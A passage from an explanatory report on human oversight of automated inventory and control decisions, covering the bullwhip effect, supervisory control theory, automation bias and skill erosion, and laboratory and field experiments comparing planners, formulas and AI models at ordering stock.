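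Sharing data therefore removes more than half of the variance, but much remains because every stage still revises its target and waits for deliveries. The people who oversee the software can reduce the remaining variance by changing its settings. If the shop averages ten weeks of sales instead of five, its ratio falls from 2.12 to 1.48. If *L* doubles to 4 while the average stays at five weeks, the ratio rises to 3.88. A fixed stock target would remove this source of amplification, since the shop would reorder only what it had sold, but it would leave the shop short after a lasting rise in demand. A longer average can also leave the shop short after such a rise, though less severely.

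The forecasting method matters even when two methods are equally accurate. Exponential smoothing averages past demand, giving recent weeks more weight. Chen and colleagues compare it with a simple average that has the same forecast error under steady, independent demand. With *L* = 2 and *p* = 5, the ratio is 2.87 for exponential smoothing and 2.12 for the simple average. A planner who chose between them on forecast accuracy alone would miss this difference, and the supplier would bear much of the resulting cost.

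Dejonckheere, Disney and colleagues (2003) used control theory in *Measuring and avoiding the bullwhip effect* to argue that rules which always order up to an updated target amplify swings in demand, whatever the forecasting method. This conclusion was slightly too broad, because in a 2014 result described in the review *Operations & Supply Chain Management* (2025), forecasts that gradually flatten a trend avoid amplification for some patterns of demand. To reduce amplification, Dejonckheere and colleagues propose closing only a fraction of the gap between stock and target each period. This smooths orders but makes stock slower to recover after a surge in demand, so the rule suits factories where changing the rate of production is expensive.

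Real figures can differ greatly from the example. In data from a large retailer and a consumer goods manufacturer, Dejonckheere and colleagues found that the standard deviation of retail sales was typically 0.15 to 0.5 times the mean, while that of production orders was 2 to 3 times the mean. Part of that gap may arise because their charts show sales by week and production by day. In *deepbullwhip*, Arief (2026) simulated a four-stage semiconductor chain in which the variance grew 427-fold on average. Under the same ordering rule, the severity of the amplification differed by a factor of 155 between artificial demand and real industry billings.

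A high ratio also does not necessarily mean a large loss. Arief cites earlier work showing that the ratio can be useless for judging cost unless analysts connect it to details such as lead times and the interval between decisions. Orders of 128 and 92 may hardly affect a supplier with a half-empty warehouse and flexible staff, but they would affect a foundry at full capacity.

### Correcting the same shortage twice

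A person who intervenes in a delayed feedback loop can cause swings that the software would have avoided. Suppose a shop sells 50 lamps a week and wants 60 on the shelf at the end of each week. Orders take three weeks to arrive. In week 1, customers buy 20 extra lamps, and the software treats this as a one-off. It orders enough to bring the total number of lamps on the shelf and on order to 210, which is the 60 for the shelf plus three weeks' sales.

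The software replaces the missing 20 lamps at once by ordering 70. That order will not arrive until week 4, so the shelf still looks 20 short at the end of weeks 2 and 3. Both times, a worried planner sets the order at 70.

| End of week | On the shelf | Already on the way | Software proposes | Planner orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 40 | 120 | 50 | 70 |
| 3 | 40 | 140 | 30 | 70 |
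| 4 | 60 | 140 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 80 | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| 6 | 100 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 7 | 60 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

By the end of week 6, the shop has 40 surplus lamps. If the planner had done nothing, the stock would have returned to 60 lamps in week 4 and stayed there. The supplier would have received one order for 70 and then steady orders for 50, instead of three orders for 70 followed by one for 10.

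Week 3 is the hardest week for the planner. Shelf stock is a third below target, and the software proposes ordering fewer lamps than the shop sells in a week. Each override makes the next sound proposal look stranger, and a conscientious reviewer would probably take this one for a fault. But the proposal is right because it accounts for the planner's first unnecessary correction.

The planner makes this mistake by comparing the target with only the stock on the shelf. In the rule that Dejonckheere and colleagues analyse, the software compares the target with the inventory position, which is stock on hand plus goods on order minus unfilled customer orders. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) reports that many players of the beer game, a classroom supply chain simulation, also fail to count goods they have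 already ordered. A screen that showed lamps on order beside lamps on the shelf would make the error less likely.

Doing nothing can also be wrong. If the carrier had lost the first 70 lamps, as it lost the jackets in the earlier example, the shop would have needed another 70, even though the shelf would have looked the same in weeks 2 and 3.

### What a supervisor can prevent

A supervisor can cancel an order before its release but cannot make a late ship arrive. The branch of control theory that Ramadge and Wonham founded formalizes this distinction. In this theory, as in the first section, the "supervisor" is a rule, but the main result also holds for a person with a stop button because it concerns which events anyone can stop.

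In their 1989 survey *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*, Ramadge and Wonham describe a plant as a series of separate events, such as a machine starting, finishing, breaking down or returning from repair. A supervisor can disable controllable events, such as a start, but not uncontrollable ones, such as a breakdown, which can happen whenever the state of the plant allows. It decides which controllable events to permit next based on the events so far. According to *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018), a supervisor differs from a conventional controller in that it does not force events to happen.

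A specification lists the sequences of events that the plant's owner will accept, together with the beginnings of those sequences. The specification is controllable if no uncontrollable event can lead out of it. This means that if the plant can produce a listed sequence *s* followed by an uncontrollable event *u*, the specification must also list *s* followed by *u*. Ramadge and Wonham prove that a supervisor can hold the plant to exactly the specified behaviour only if the specification is controllable.

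Suppose a machine drops finished parts into a buffer, a holding area with room for three. The owner's specification is that no part may arrive while the buffer is full. Starting the machine is controllable, but nobody can stop it from finishing a part once it is running. If the machine starts when the buffer holds three parts, the specification has not yet been broken, but a fourth part may arrive next and nobody can block it. The specification therefore fails the condition. A stricter rule fixes this by forbidding the machine to start while the buffer is full.

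Ramadge and Wonham analyze a small factory in which two machines feed one buffer and a third takes parts from it. Their supervisor counts the empty slots, subtracts the number of feeding machines at work, and blocks further starts when the result is zero. If a three-slot buffer holds two parts and one feeding machine is running, the other has to wait even though a slot is free. An operator who watched only the buffer would start it and might cause an overflow. The planner with the lamps made a similar mistake by not counting what was already on its way.

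The same count works outside the factory. A depot with 40 free pallet spaces and 35 pallets on the road can safely order only 5 more, unless it is certain that stored pallets will leave before the new ones arrive. The person who releases the orders has to apply the limit, because once a lorry reaches the gate, the depot can stay within the limit only by refusing goods it has already agreed to buy.

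Ramadge and Wonham show that a specification that fails the condition always has a single least restrictive version that a supervisor can enforce. This version forbids everything the original forbids and as little else as possible. Sometimes it permits nothing, which means that no supervision can provide the guarantee. For example, if there is no upper limit on what customers may buy, no supervisor can guarantee that a shop will never run out of jackets. The shop can make running out unlikely by holding a larger reserve, but it cannot rule it out.

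The supervisor also has to observe enough of the system. Ramadge and Wonham give the example of two vehicles on a one-way track with four sections, where the supervisor cannot detect one of the crossings between sections and can block only some of them. To ensure that the vehicles never share a section, their rule keeps the second vehicle at the station until the first has reached the fourth section. A supervisor with poor information can still keep a system safe, but often only by delaying operations. There may also be no single best rule when observation is incomplete.

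Calculating the rule can be impractical. Wonham and colleagues note that a plant with ten machines, each with five possible states, has about 10 million states overall. Ramadge and Wonham's single supervisor for the three-machine factory already had 96 states, and they replaced it with several simple rules running side by side. But separate rules can conflict and halt the plant, so someone still has to check how they combine.

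Bordel, Alcarria and Robles (2021), in *Controlling Supervised Industry 4.0 Processes through Logic Rules and Tensor Deformation Functions*, object that earlier supervisory methods assume an interface through which the supervisor can intervene. Many autonomous devices lack one, as do human workers. Their method checks whether a process stays close enough to a flexible model of correct work, which should reduce false alarms when people do the right tasks in an unusual order. But detecting a deviation does not give the supervisor a way to correct it. A supervisor who learns of a bad weld but cannot stop the line can only limit the consequences.

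### When reviewing decisions pays

A planner who can stop any order still has to know which ones to stop. The first section counted errors caught and sound orders spoiled. Adding what each is worth gives the average value of review per decision:

value = *e* · *h* · *G* − (1 − *e*) · *f* · *C*

- *e* is the share of machine decisions that are wrong.
- *h* is the share of those wrong decisions that the reviewer catches and corrects.
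- *G* is the average gain from correcting one.
- *f* is the share of sound decisions that the reviewer spoils.
- *C* is the average cost of spoiling one.

Suppose, using invented figures, that 5 per cent of the software's orders are wrong. The reviewer catches 60 per cent of them but also spoils 10 per cent of the sound orders. Correcting an error gains 100 euros, and spoiling a sound order loses 100. Per order, review gains 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3 euros and loses 0.95 × 0.1 × 100 = 9.50 euros, a net loss of 6.50 euros before the reviewer's salary.

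This reviewer is six times as likely to change a wrong order as a sound one. But there are 19 sound orders for every wrong one, so if correcting a wrong order and spoiling a sound one matter equally, the reviewer would have to be 19 times as likely for review to do as much good as harm. At the reviewer's current rate of catching errors, that means spoiling no more than about 3.2 per cent of the sound orders. Even a reviewer who caught every error would do more harm than good by spoiling more than about 5.3 per cent.

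Human review can become unprofitable when the software improves, even if the reviewer's skill stays the same. With the same skill and stakes, review pays as long as more than about 14 per cent of the software's orders are wrong. If a new version of the software cuts its errors from 20 to 5 per cent, the value of review falls from a gain of 4 euros per order to a loss of 6.50. A firm that keeps its approval process because it worked well with the old software may be losing money on it.

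Unequal stakes can reverse the result. If each error caught saves more than about 317 euros while each spoiled order still costs 100, the same reviewer is worth having. This makes a stronger case for reviewing rare, expensive decisions, such as a multi-year contract, than for reviewing routine reorders. Averages can be misleading when a few decisions account for most of the money at stake. One missed order for 10,000 coats may cost more than a year of small corrections saves, so a firm should calculate the value of review separately for large and small orders.

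Time also limits how many decisions people can review. Suppose a retailer's software places 20,000 orders a day. Five planners each have six hours to check them, and a proper check takes five minutes. Together they can check 360 orders, or 1.8 per cent. If they tried to check all 20,000, they would have 5.4 seconds for each.

At an error rate of 5 per cent, the software makes 1,000 wrong orders a day. A random selection of 360 orders would contain about 18 of them, and planners with the skill assumed above would correct about 11 while spoiling 34 sound orders. If an alert system picked the 360 orders instead, and half of them were wrong, the same planners would correct 108 errors and spoil 18 sound orders. The result would be a gain of 9,000 euros a day instead of a loss of about 2,300. Because the planners' skill is the same in both cases, the whole improvement comes from the alerts.

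About 820 wrong orders would still go out unexamined. Planners could not estimate that number from the alerts, because they would see only the orders the alert system had picked. A small random sample is therefore worth checking as well, to measure the overall error rate. If planners carefully examined 360 random orders and found 18 errors, they could put the rate at roughly 3 to 7 per cent. They could examine the sample after the orders had gone out and leave them unchanged, so they would not risk making a correct order wrong.

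### The skill that automation wears away

The formula treats the reviewer's skill as fixed, but Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation erodes that skill. The paper is about process plants, with examples from aircraft. Designers had automated whatever they could and left operators to watch the system and take over when it failed.

Operators need practice to take over from an automated system, but automation has removed their chance to get it. Bainbridge cites studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so a former expert who has spent years watching screens may handle the plant like a beginner. They also cannot easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or from a clumsy correction. Since operators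 now take over mainly when something unusual has happened, they need more skill than they did before automation.

Knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often and learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge warned that automated plants of the time were relying on operators who had learned by running plants manually, and that later generations would not have this experience. Operators also need to know the current state of the process. In manually run plants, some came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to see what the process was doing. An operator called to an alarm does not have this time and has to act on very little information.

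Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, since people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. The automation may also hide a developing fault by compensating for it. For example, if a cold store's insulation is failing, the controller can hold the temperature steady by running the cooling harder, until the cooling reaches its limit and the temperature rises quickly.

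The hardest problem is checking a machine that makes better decisions than its supervisor. If a firm installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough, the firm cannot expect that same judgment to identify the computer's wrong decisions. The supervisor can only judge whether a decision seems acceptable overall, and Bainbridge calls checking the computer's decisions "an impossible task".

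The task is more feasible when the supervisor knows something the computer does not. A planner cannot recalculate 20,000 forecasts but can know that a carrier has lost a shipment. Bainbridge's evidence comes from control rooms, where the danger is boredom, whereas a planner with hundreds of recommendations to approve has too much to look at. The half-hour limit on attention therefore does not transfer directly, but the argument about lost practice probably does. Suppose a planner starts out catching 60 per cent of errors and spoiling 3 per cent of sound orders, which yields a small gain with the earlier stakes. If years of routine approval change these figures to 40 and 5 per cent, review loses 2.75 euros per order.

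Designers can make a system depend less on the operator's vigilance. Bainbridge recommends automatic alarms for rare events, and further alarms to detect when the first ones fail, but warns that too many flashing lights confuse people. Automatic systems should fail obviously instead of getting gradually worse. The plant should shut itself down where stopping is simple and cheap. Where a failure develops within seconds, the response has to be automatic and reliable. If engineers cannot achieve that and the consequences are unacceptable, they should not build the plant.

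Bainbridge argues that if people must check a computer's individual decisions, the computer has to make them by a method and at a speed that people can follow, even if another method is technically better. A retailer, for example, might choose a slightly less accurate forecast that planners can trace from sales to order. This makes sense only if the errors planners catch as a result are worth more than the lost accuracy, which won't be true for every firm.

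The other approach is to train operators, who could run the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, where that is impractical, practise on a simulator. A simple simulator can teach how a process generally behaves, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge argues that training for extreme situations should teach general strategies instead of specific responses.

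Operators need more practice as the automation improves. Suppose an operator works 200 shifts a year and the automation fails once in 1,000 shifts. The operator takes over about once in five years. If engineers make the system ten times as reliable, the operator takes over about once in fifty years, and most operators will retire without ever having to do so. Half an hour of manual running in each shift would provide 100 hours of practice a year in either case. This is why Bainbridge suggests that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

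Planners could practise without putting orders at risk. They could write down their own order for a few items before seeing the software's figure, let the software's order go out, and compare the two once sales are known. The firm would learn which planners tend to improve on the software and for which products. This would exercise the planners' judgment but would not prepare a warehouse for losing its computers, because planners would still get stock and sales figures from the usual screens.

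### When human knowledge improves an algorithm

Bainbridge's impossible task suggests that people have little to add once a machine decides better than they do. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (Chen, Hu and Li, 2022) examines this mathematically. In its model, an algorithm recommends a number, such as a price, and a person uses experience to set an upper limit, or guardrail. The firm uses whichever is lower, so the limit has an effect only when the recommendation exceeds it.

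Let *A* be the algorithm's decision, *H* the human limit and *loss*(*x*) the cost of choosing *x* instead of the unknown best decision. The benefit of the limit is the average of

*loss*(*A*) − *loss*(*H*)

over all decisions, counting zero whenever *A* is below *H*. A limit that always lies above the best decision can never do harm, since it only pulls excessive recommendations closer to the right value. But a very high limit hardly ever takes effect. A limit below the best decision catches more of the algorithm's excesses but also cuts down some good recommendations. Like the override formula, this weighs errors corrected against sound decisions spoiled, but here the size of each error counts directly.

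The person's room for error shrinks as the algorithm gets more data. Suppose the software estimates average weekly demand from past weekly sales, which have a standard deviation of 20, and the loss is the squared error. A planner caps the estimate but unknowingly sets the cap below the true average. Under Chen, Hu and Li's conditions, with four weeks of data the cap is sure to help if it is no more than about 7 units too low, and sure not to help if it is 10 or more too low. With 100 weeks of data, these thresholds fall to about 1.4 and 2 units. Few planners know average demand that precisely. Limits set by a person usually bring no benefit when the algorithm keeps approaching the best decision as data accumulate and the person's knowledge stays the same.

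Chen, Hu and Li cite a field experiment consistent with this, in which merchants' changes lowered profit overall but raised it for growing products with little sales history. In their model, a human limit can also help in three situations where more data would not remove the algorithm's error.

The algorithm may lack an important fact. Chen, Hu and Li give the example of a petrol station whose pricing software has no data on a competitor's prices. If the two stations have always raised and lowered their prices together, the software's data will show few customers leaving when the price rises, because the rival was raising prices too. The software then recommends too high a price, and more data of the same kind will only reinforce the error.

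As an invented example, suppose the station's sales are 100 − 2 × its own price + the rival's price. With perfectly matched price histories, the software will settle on a price of 50. If the rival now charges 40, the station sells 40 units at 50 and takes in 2,000. A manager who looks across the road and matches the rival sells 60 units at 40 and takes in 2,400. The best price would be 35, so the manager's rule is crude, but it beats the software because it uses the rival's current price, which the software lacks. Chen, Hu and Li prove that matching helps when the rival's price is not too far below the level that competition would normally produce, so following a rival into a reckless price war could lose money.

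The algorithm may also use the wrong model of demand. For example, software that assumes a straight-line relation between price and sales will misjudge a product that people stop buying above a certain price. Chen, Hu and Li show that a manager can help by keeping the recommended price within the range of past prices around the most profitable one. The manager can do this from records of past prices and profits, without a theory of demand.

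The third case, bad data, is the closest to everyday replenishment. Suppose a shop could sell 100 jackets a week but had none in stock for two of the last five weeks. Its records show sales of 100, 100, 0, 0 and 100, and software that treats sales as demand and averages them will forecast 60. It will then order too little and cause more weeks without stock, which will lower the forecast again. A planner who remembers that the shop ran out could set a minimum forecast of 90, which is still 10 below actual demand but much closer than 60. Like a cap on order size, the minimum needs a separate basis, such as sales in weeks when the shop had stock.

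## Laboratory experiments with people supervising automated decisions

A planner can correct a bad forecast only if they notice it in time. Laboratory experiments can measure how often people notice such errors because researchers introduce the errors themselves. Some experiments simulate process control, with participants watching an automated plant and stepping in when something goes wrong. Others are inventory games in which participants decide how much stock to order.

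### Automation bias and complacency

People who work with reliable automation tend to check it too little, which psychologists call complacency. Automation bias, or over-reliance on a machine, leads to two kinds of error. A person makes an omission error by overlooking a problem that the machine failed to report, as when a cold-store operator misses a rising temperature because no alarm sounded. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, such as replacing a working compressor because of a faulty software diagnosis when the real problem was an open door.

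Aviation Today (2000) describes an experiment in which Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick put 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator. Half had an automated aid and the rest relied on their instruments. The aided volunteers had a far lower response rate than the others. An aid can thus make people miss things they would have noticed without it.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed studies of complacency and automation bias. They found that experts as well as novices became complacent when other tasks competed for their attention, and that simple practice did not prevent this. They also concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. A second approver may therefore miss the same errors as the first.

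Experiencing automation failures during training seems to prevent some supervision errors. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had 24 participants run a simulated plant with a system that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some participants experienced faults for which no alarm sounded, while the others were only told that failures might occur. Those who had experienced the missed alarms were less complacent about alarms afterwards and made fewer omission errors. But they did not check the diagnoses more or make fewer commission errors, although a study of 24 people could easily miss a modest effect. A firm that wants planners to question proposed orders would probably have to show them some wrong proposals during training, since experience of missed alerts may not carry over.

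These participants had too few alarms. In an alarm flood, one fault sets off dozens within minutes, and the operator must work out which one points to the cause. People learn from missed alarms to check the plant themselves, but an operator who receives 60 alarms in two minutes has only two seconds for each, so the benefit Bahner and colleagues found may not extend to floods.

### Routine work and takeover

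Automation can collect information, analyse it, choose an action and carry it out. Replenishment software that only forecasts demand is less automated than software that also proposes an order, and software that places the order is more automated still. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, 2020) summarises a 2014 meta-analysis, led by Onnasch, of 18 experiments that varied this degree of automation. More automation improved performance and reduced workload while it worked, but people who had relied on more of it did worse when it failed. The researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

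The meta-analysis measured the effect with a rank correlation, which is +1 if performance always rises with automation and −1 if it always falls. The correlation averaged 0.51 for routine performance, across 16 experiments, and −0.34 for how well people took over after a breakdown, across nine experiments. Both averages differ significantly from zero, but ranks show only the direction of a change, not its size. A takeover that took two seconds longer would count the same as one that destroyed the plant, provided both differences were statistically significant.

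Takeover performance seemed to suffer most when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. For experiments that made this change, the correlation with takeover performance was −0.90, but that figure appears to rest on only two experiments, both from Dietrich Manzey's group in Berlin. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012) reports one of them. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids in States of Sleep Loss* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2011) reports the other, which studied operators who were short of sleep.

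The meta-analysis recommends keeping people involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever takeover is a serious concern. A planner who works out some orders should cope better with an outage than one who only approves finished proposals. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999) explored intermediate levels of automation, which researchers had proposed as a way to keep operators involved. But the meta-analysis found no level of automation that improved routine work without making takeover worse.

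### Tests with professional operators

Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students. Only one of those four, with air traffic controllers, has a result for takeover, and it shows no effect of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the lumberjack effect may hold for simple tasks that students can learn in a few hours, but doubt that it holds in complex plants.

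*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020) reports an experiment with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews' awareness of the situation improved with more automation, contrary to the prediction that it would decline. The experiment found no effect on workload or on how the crews handled failures.

Wickens and colleagues reply that the automation in this study apparently never failed. The automation was software that guided crews through procedures, and the failure was in a plant valve that did not close. They also object that the awareness test had crews identify which readings were important rather than report their current values. Eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference, and the crews' own ratings did point towards a lumberjack effect.

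The objection about the valve is persuasive. A planner whose software helps to find a new supplier after a factory fire is in a different position from one whose software is down. The nuclear study suggests that automation can help professionals in the first situation, but it hardly tests the second. Even so, Jamieson and Skraaning are right that there is very little evidence on takeover by professionals. Research on drivers of partly automated cars is also inconclusive. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, describe its findings as mixed, since some studies report unsuitable levels of mental workload and others report about the same workload as in manual driving.

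### What the ordering software could do alone

In an inventory game, the software keeps proposing orders, and some of them are wrong. Before testing people, Baek and colleagues measured how well the software did without them on InventoryBench, a set of 1,320 ordering problems they built. Of these, 720 use artificial demand in ten patterns, such as steady sales, a sudden rise or a seasonal cycle. The other 600 use the weekly sales of 200 products from the clothing retailer H&M in 2019. Goods arrive immediately in a third of the problems and after four periods in another third. In the rest, each order is equally likely to arrive after one, two or three periods or not at all.

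The score is the profit divided by the profit from meeting all demand without ever holding leftover stock. Nobody can achieve that, so even an excellent method scores below 1, and an overall loss counts as zero. Baek and colleagues compared a standard formula, much like the one for the jackets, with AI models. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash, the results were:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.445 |
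| AI model alone | 0.494 |
| AI model estimates demand and lead time, formula calculates the order | 0.501 |
| AI model sees the formula's order and makes the final decision | 0.538 |

The best combination scored 21 per cent higher than the formula. Its advantage was largest in problems where orders could disappear, where it scored 0.385 and the formula scored 0.154. In one such problem, the formula proposed ordering nothing because it counted 936 units in transit. The AI model identified several overdue shipments as lost, reduced the figure to 390 and ordered 210 units.

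When demand was steady, the formula scored 0.802 and the AI model alone scored 0.653. This was partly because the model treated random variation as a trend. In one problem, demand averaged about 100 a period and then reached 145. The model forecast 145 to 150 for the next period, but demand over the next five was 115, 89, 102, 73 and 63. The model also responded too little to costs. When unsold stock became much cheaper relative to missed sales, stock levels rose noticeably under the formula but hardly changed under the model alone.

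The best combination also scored highest with Grok 4.1 Fast, at 0.514. Showing GPT-5 Mini the formula's order raised its score only from 0.460 to 0.461.

### When people make the final decision

Baek and colleagues then ran a classroom experiment with 69 participants. It used three H&M products: swimwear that arrived at once, a blazer that took one period to arrive, and trousers that took one period but had a 25 per cent chance of never arriving. Each participant was to manage all three, with a different, randomly assigned form of oversight for each. Some ran out of time, so there were 187 results instead of 207. For comparison, the researchers ran the formula and the AI model on the same three products without a person.

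| Who decides | Average score | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 | – |
| AI model, with human guidance every four periods | 0.464 | ±0.018 |
| Person, after seeing the formula's order | 0.466 | ±0.025 |
| AI model, after seeing the formula's order | 0.482 | ±0.007 |
| Person, after seeing both orders and the AI model's reasons | 0.534 | ±0.020 |

Letting a person make the final decision produced statistically significant improvements over both the formula and the AI model. People also did significantly better with the AI model's proposals than with the formula's alone, and significantly better when they finalised the model's orders than when they only gave the model guidance. Baek and colleagues had registered their hypotheses beforehand, so they could not pick only the comparisons that turned out well.

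The effect of guidance is less clear. The AI model scored 0.018 lower with guidance than without it, but Baek and colleagues report no test of this difference. Judging by the published intervals, the difference is about 1.8 standard errors, slightly below the 1.96 usually required for statistical significance. Guidance may have done some harm or none, but there is no sign that it helped.

The experiment cannot show why guidance worked less well than final approval, because the two differed in more than one way. Participants who gave guidance could intervene only every four periods and had to give advice in words instead of entering a quantity. Baek and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger model or a better channel for guidance could narrow or even reverse the gap.

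### Which errors people corrected

To find out how people improved on the AI model, Baek and colleagues compared its proposals with the participants' final orders. The two often diverged just after a jump in demand. In summer, participants ordered fewer blazers than the model proposed, and as autumn approached, they ordered more than it proposed.

In the later periods, participants ordered more trousers than the model proposed. The model did not always detect that the formula was still counting lost orders, but many participants apparently did. One participant giving guidance told the model that "in-transit inventory is inaccurate" and to ignore the figure.

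The planner with the lost jackets failed to catch this error, but it was easier to find in the game. Participants had only one product to watch, and the trousers normally arrived after one period, so a missing delivery was soon overdue. A quarter of all orders disappeared, which also gave participants several chances to work out what was happening.

The comparison uses average orders in each period, so it shows that people's changes went in the right direction on average, but not how many lost orders each person detected or how many sound proposals they made worse. Because profit rose, the good changes must have outweighed the bad ones. Baek and colleagues argue that people and AI models add value through the same kind of reasoning about context but do not always overlook the same things.

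### How many people benefit

A higher average does not prove that anyone did better with the AI model than both they and the model would have done alone. Suppose that, working alone, the model scores 0.5, half the participants score 0.4 and the other half score 0.6. If the weaker half copy the model and the stronger half ignore it, the participants' average rises from 0.5 to 0.55, although nobody has beaten both their own solo score and the model's.

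Baek and colleagues therefore define a person's benefit as their score with the AI model minus either their score without it or the model's score alone, whichever is better. Participants working without the model still had the formula's proposal. Because each person played each game only once, nobody's benefit can be observed directly, so the researchers calculate the smallest share of people who must have benefited.

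They do this by comparing groups. For each person who worked without the AI model, they take the higher of that person's score and the model's. For any score *t*,

share who benefit ≥ share of assisted people above *t* − share of the comparison group above *t*

If 80 per cent of assisted people score above 0.5, but only 30 per cent of the comparison group do, then at least 50 per cent of the assisted people must have benefited, because only 30 per cent would have scored that high without the model. The researchers use the threshold *t* that gives the largest gap between the two groups.

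The estimated minimum share is 60.5 per cent for the swimwear, 30.2 per cent for the blazer and 35.9 per cent for the trousers. Baek and colleagues call these figures conservative because the true shares may be higher. However, each group had only about 21 people, and the largest gap between groups partly reflects chance. Two groups of 21 from the same population would often show a gap of 14 percentage points or more at some score. The 95 per cent intervals all exclude zero, but the estimate cannot be negative, so this offers little reassurance.

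The average benefit was 0.048 for the swimwear, which is significantly above zero. It was 0.022 for the trousers and −0.012 for the blazer, and neither differs significantly from zero. The AI model was already strong on the blazer, where 70 per cent of the people without its help scored no higher than it did. The evidence that many individuals gained is therefore good for the swimwear but weak for the other two products.

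### Why other human–AI pairs did worse

Most earlier experiments had less favourable results. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23.

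The outcome depended strongly on whether people or the AI system performed better alone. The pair beat both by 0.46 where people were better, but fell short of the AI system by 0.54 where the AI system was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same study. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI system 73 per cent and the pair 69 per cent. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI system also 73 per cent and the pair 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI system.

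On this pattern, the inventory game should have produced a loss, because the AI model scored 0.482 and people with only the formula scored 0.466. It produced a gain instead, and one likely reason is that this gap is small. The people judging hotel reviews did little better than chance, so they had little basis for overruling the AI system, whereas the people ordering clothes were nearly as good as the model.

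The form of the decision may also matter. Most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed asked people to choose from a fixed set of options, and the average loss on these decisions was 0.27. A person who disagrees with the machine about a hotel review has to pick one answer, whereas a planner who disagrees about the size of an order can choose a quantity in between. If two forecasts are each off by 20 units on average and their errors are unrelated, their average is typically off by only about 14.

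That advantage shrinks if the errors are similar. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which groups combining people and AI models were more accurate than groups of either alone. It attributes this to people and AI models making systematically different errors, which cancelled out. This is consistent with Baek and colleagues' explanation of their own results.

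The choice of products probably helped as well, because all three gave people something to notice, whether a fall in demand, a season or missing deliveries. With steady demand and reliable deliveries, the formula is hard to beat and most changes would do harm. The narrow intervals around the scores reflect differences between participants and are little guide to how the results would change with other products.

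Firms can also design advice to suit the person who receives it. McLaughlin and Spiess's *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (2024, revised 2026) cites a review in which the assisted person did best in only 16 of 53 articles. In their online experiment, each participant made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions with advice from one of several algorithms. The most successful algorithm was designed on the assumption that its advice would change decisions only where the person was uncertain. People who received this advice did better than both people without advice and the best algorithm alone.

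Explanations seem to matter less. Vaccaro and colleagues found that adding an explanation or a confidence level to the machine's answer made no significant difference on average. In the inventory game, every group that saw the AI model's orders could also read its reasons, so the experiment cannot show whether the reasons helped.

Both sets of results also depend on the AI systems used. Stronger models than Gemini 3 Flash are now available, and people may be less able to improve the orders those models place.

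### From the classroom to the workplace

The participants in Baek and colleagues' experiment were volunteers in a class, and their scores did not affect their grades. Professional planners have more at stake and know the products better, which could lead to better corrections. But the game left out pressures that distort real orders, such as blame for empty shelves.

Busy planners would probably do worse than the game suggests. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency when several tasks competed for attention, but participants in the game managed one product at a time. A planner who must approve 400 proposals before an afternoon deadline works in conditions much closer to those that produce complacency. The sessions were also too short to show how judgment changes over years of routine approval, which is the danger Bainbridge described.

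Orders also failed far more often than most planners would ever see. In the trousers game, a participant who ordered every period could expect to lose one of the first four orders. If a retailer places a weekly order for each of 2,000 items and loses one order in 500, four orders go missing every week, but a planner watching a single item would wait almost ten years, on average, to see one lost. Participants learned within one game to distrust the figure for goods in transit, but years of experience would suggest to this planner that it was correct.

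## Field experiments that granted or withheld the power to override

A retailer can measure what its planners' changes are worth by letting them change the software's decisions for some products but not for others. The products that planners could not change show roughly what the software would have earned alone. If the retailer assigns products at random and both groups are large, the two groups should be similar. Unlike in the classroom game, the planners are professionals working with real money.

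### Two experiments in car-parts retail

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports on an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts. A software tool decided which parts to remove from the range, and the merchants responsible for the range could override it. Their overrides lowered profitability by 5.77 per cent.

This average combines the profit merchants added on parts in their growth stage with the profit they lost on mature and declining parts. This difference fits Chen, Hu and Li's model, in which a person's knowledge adds less as the algorithm gathers more data.

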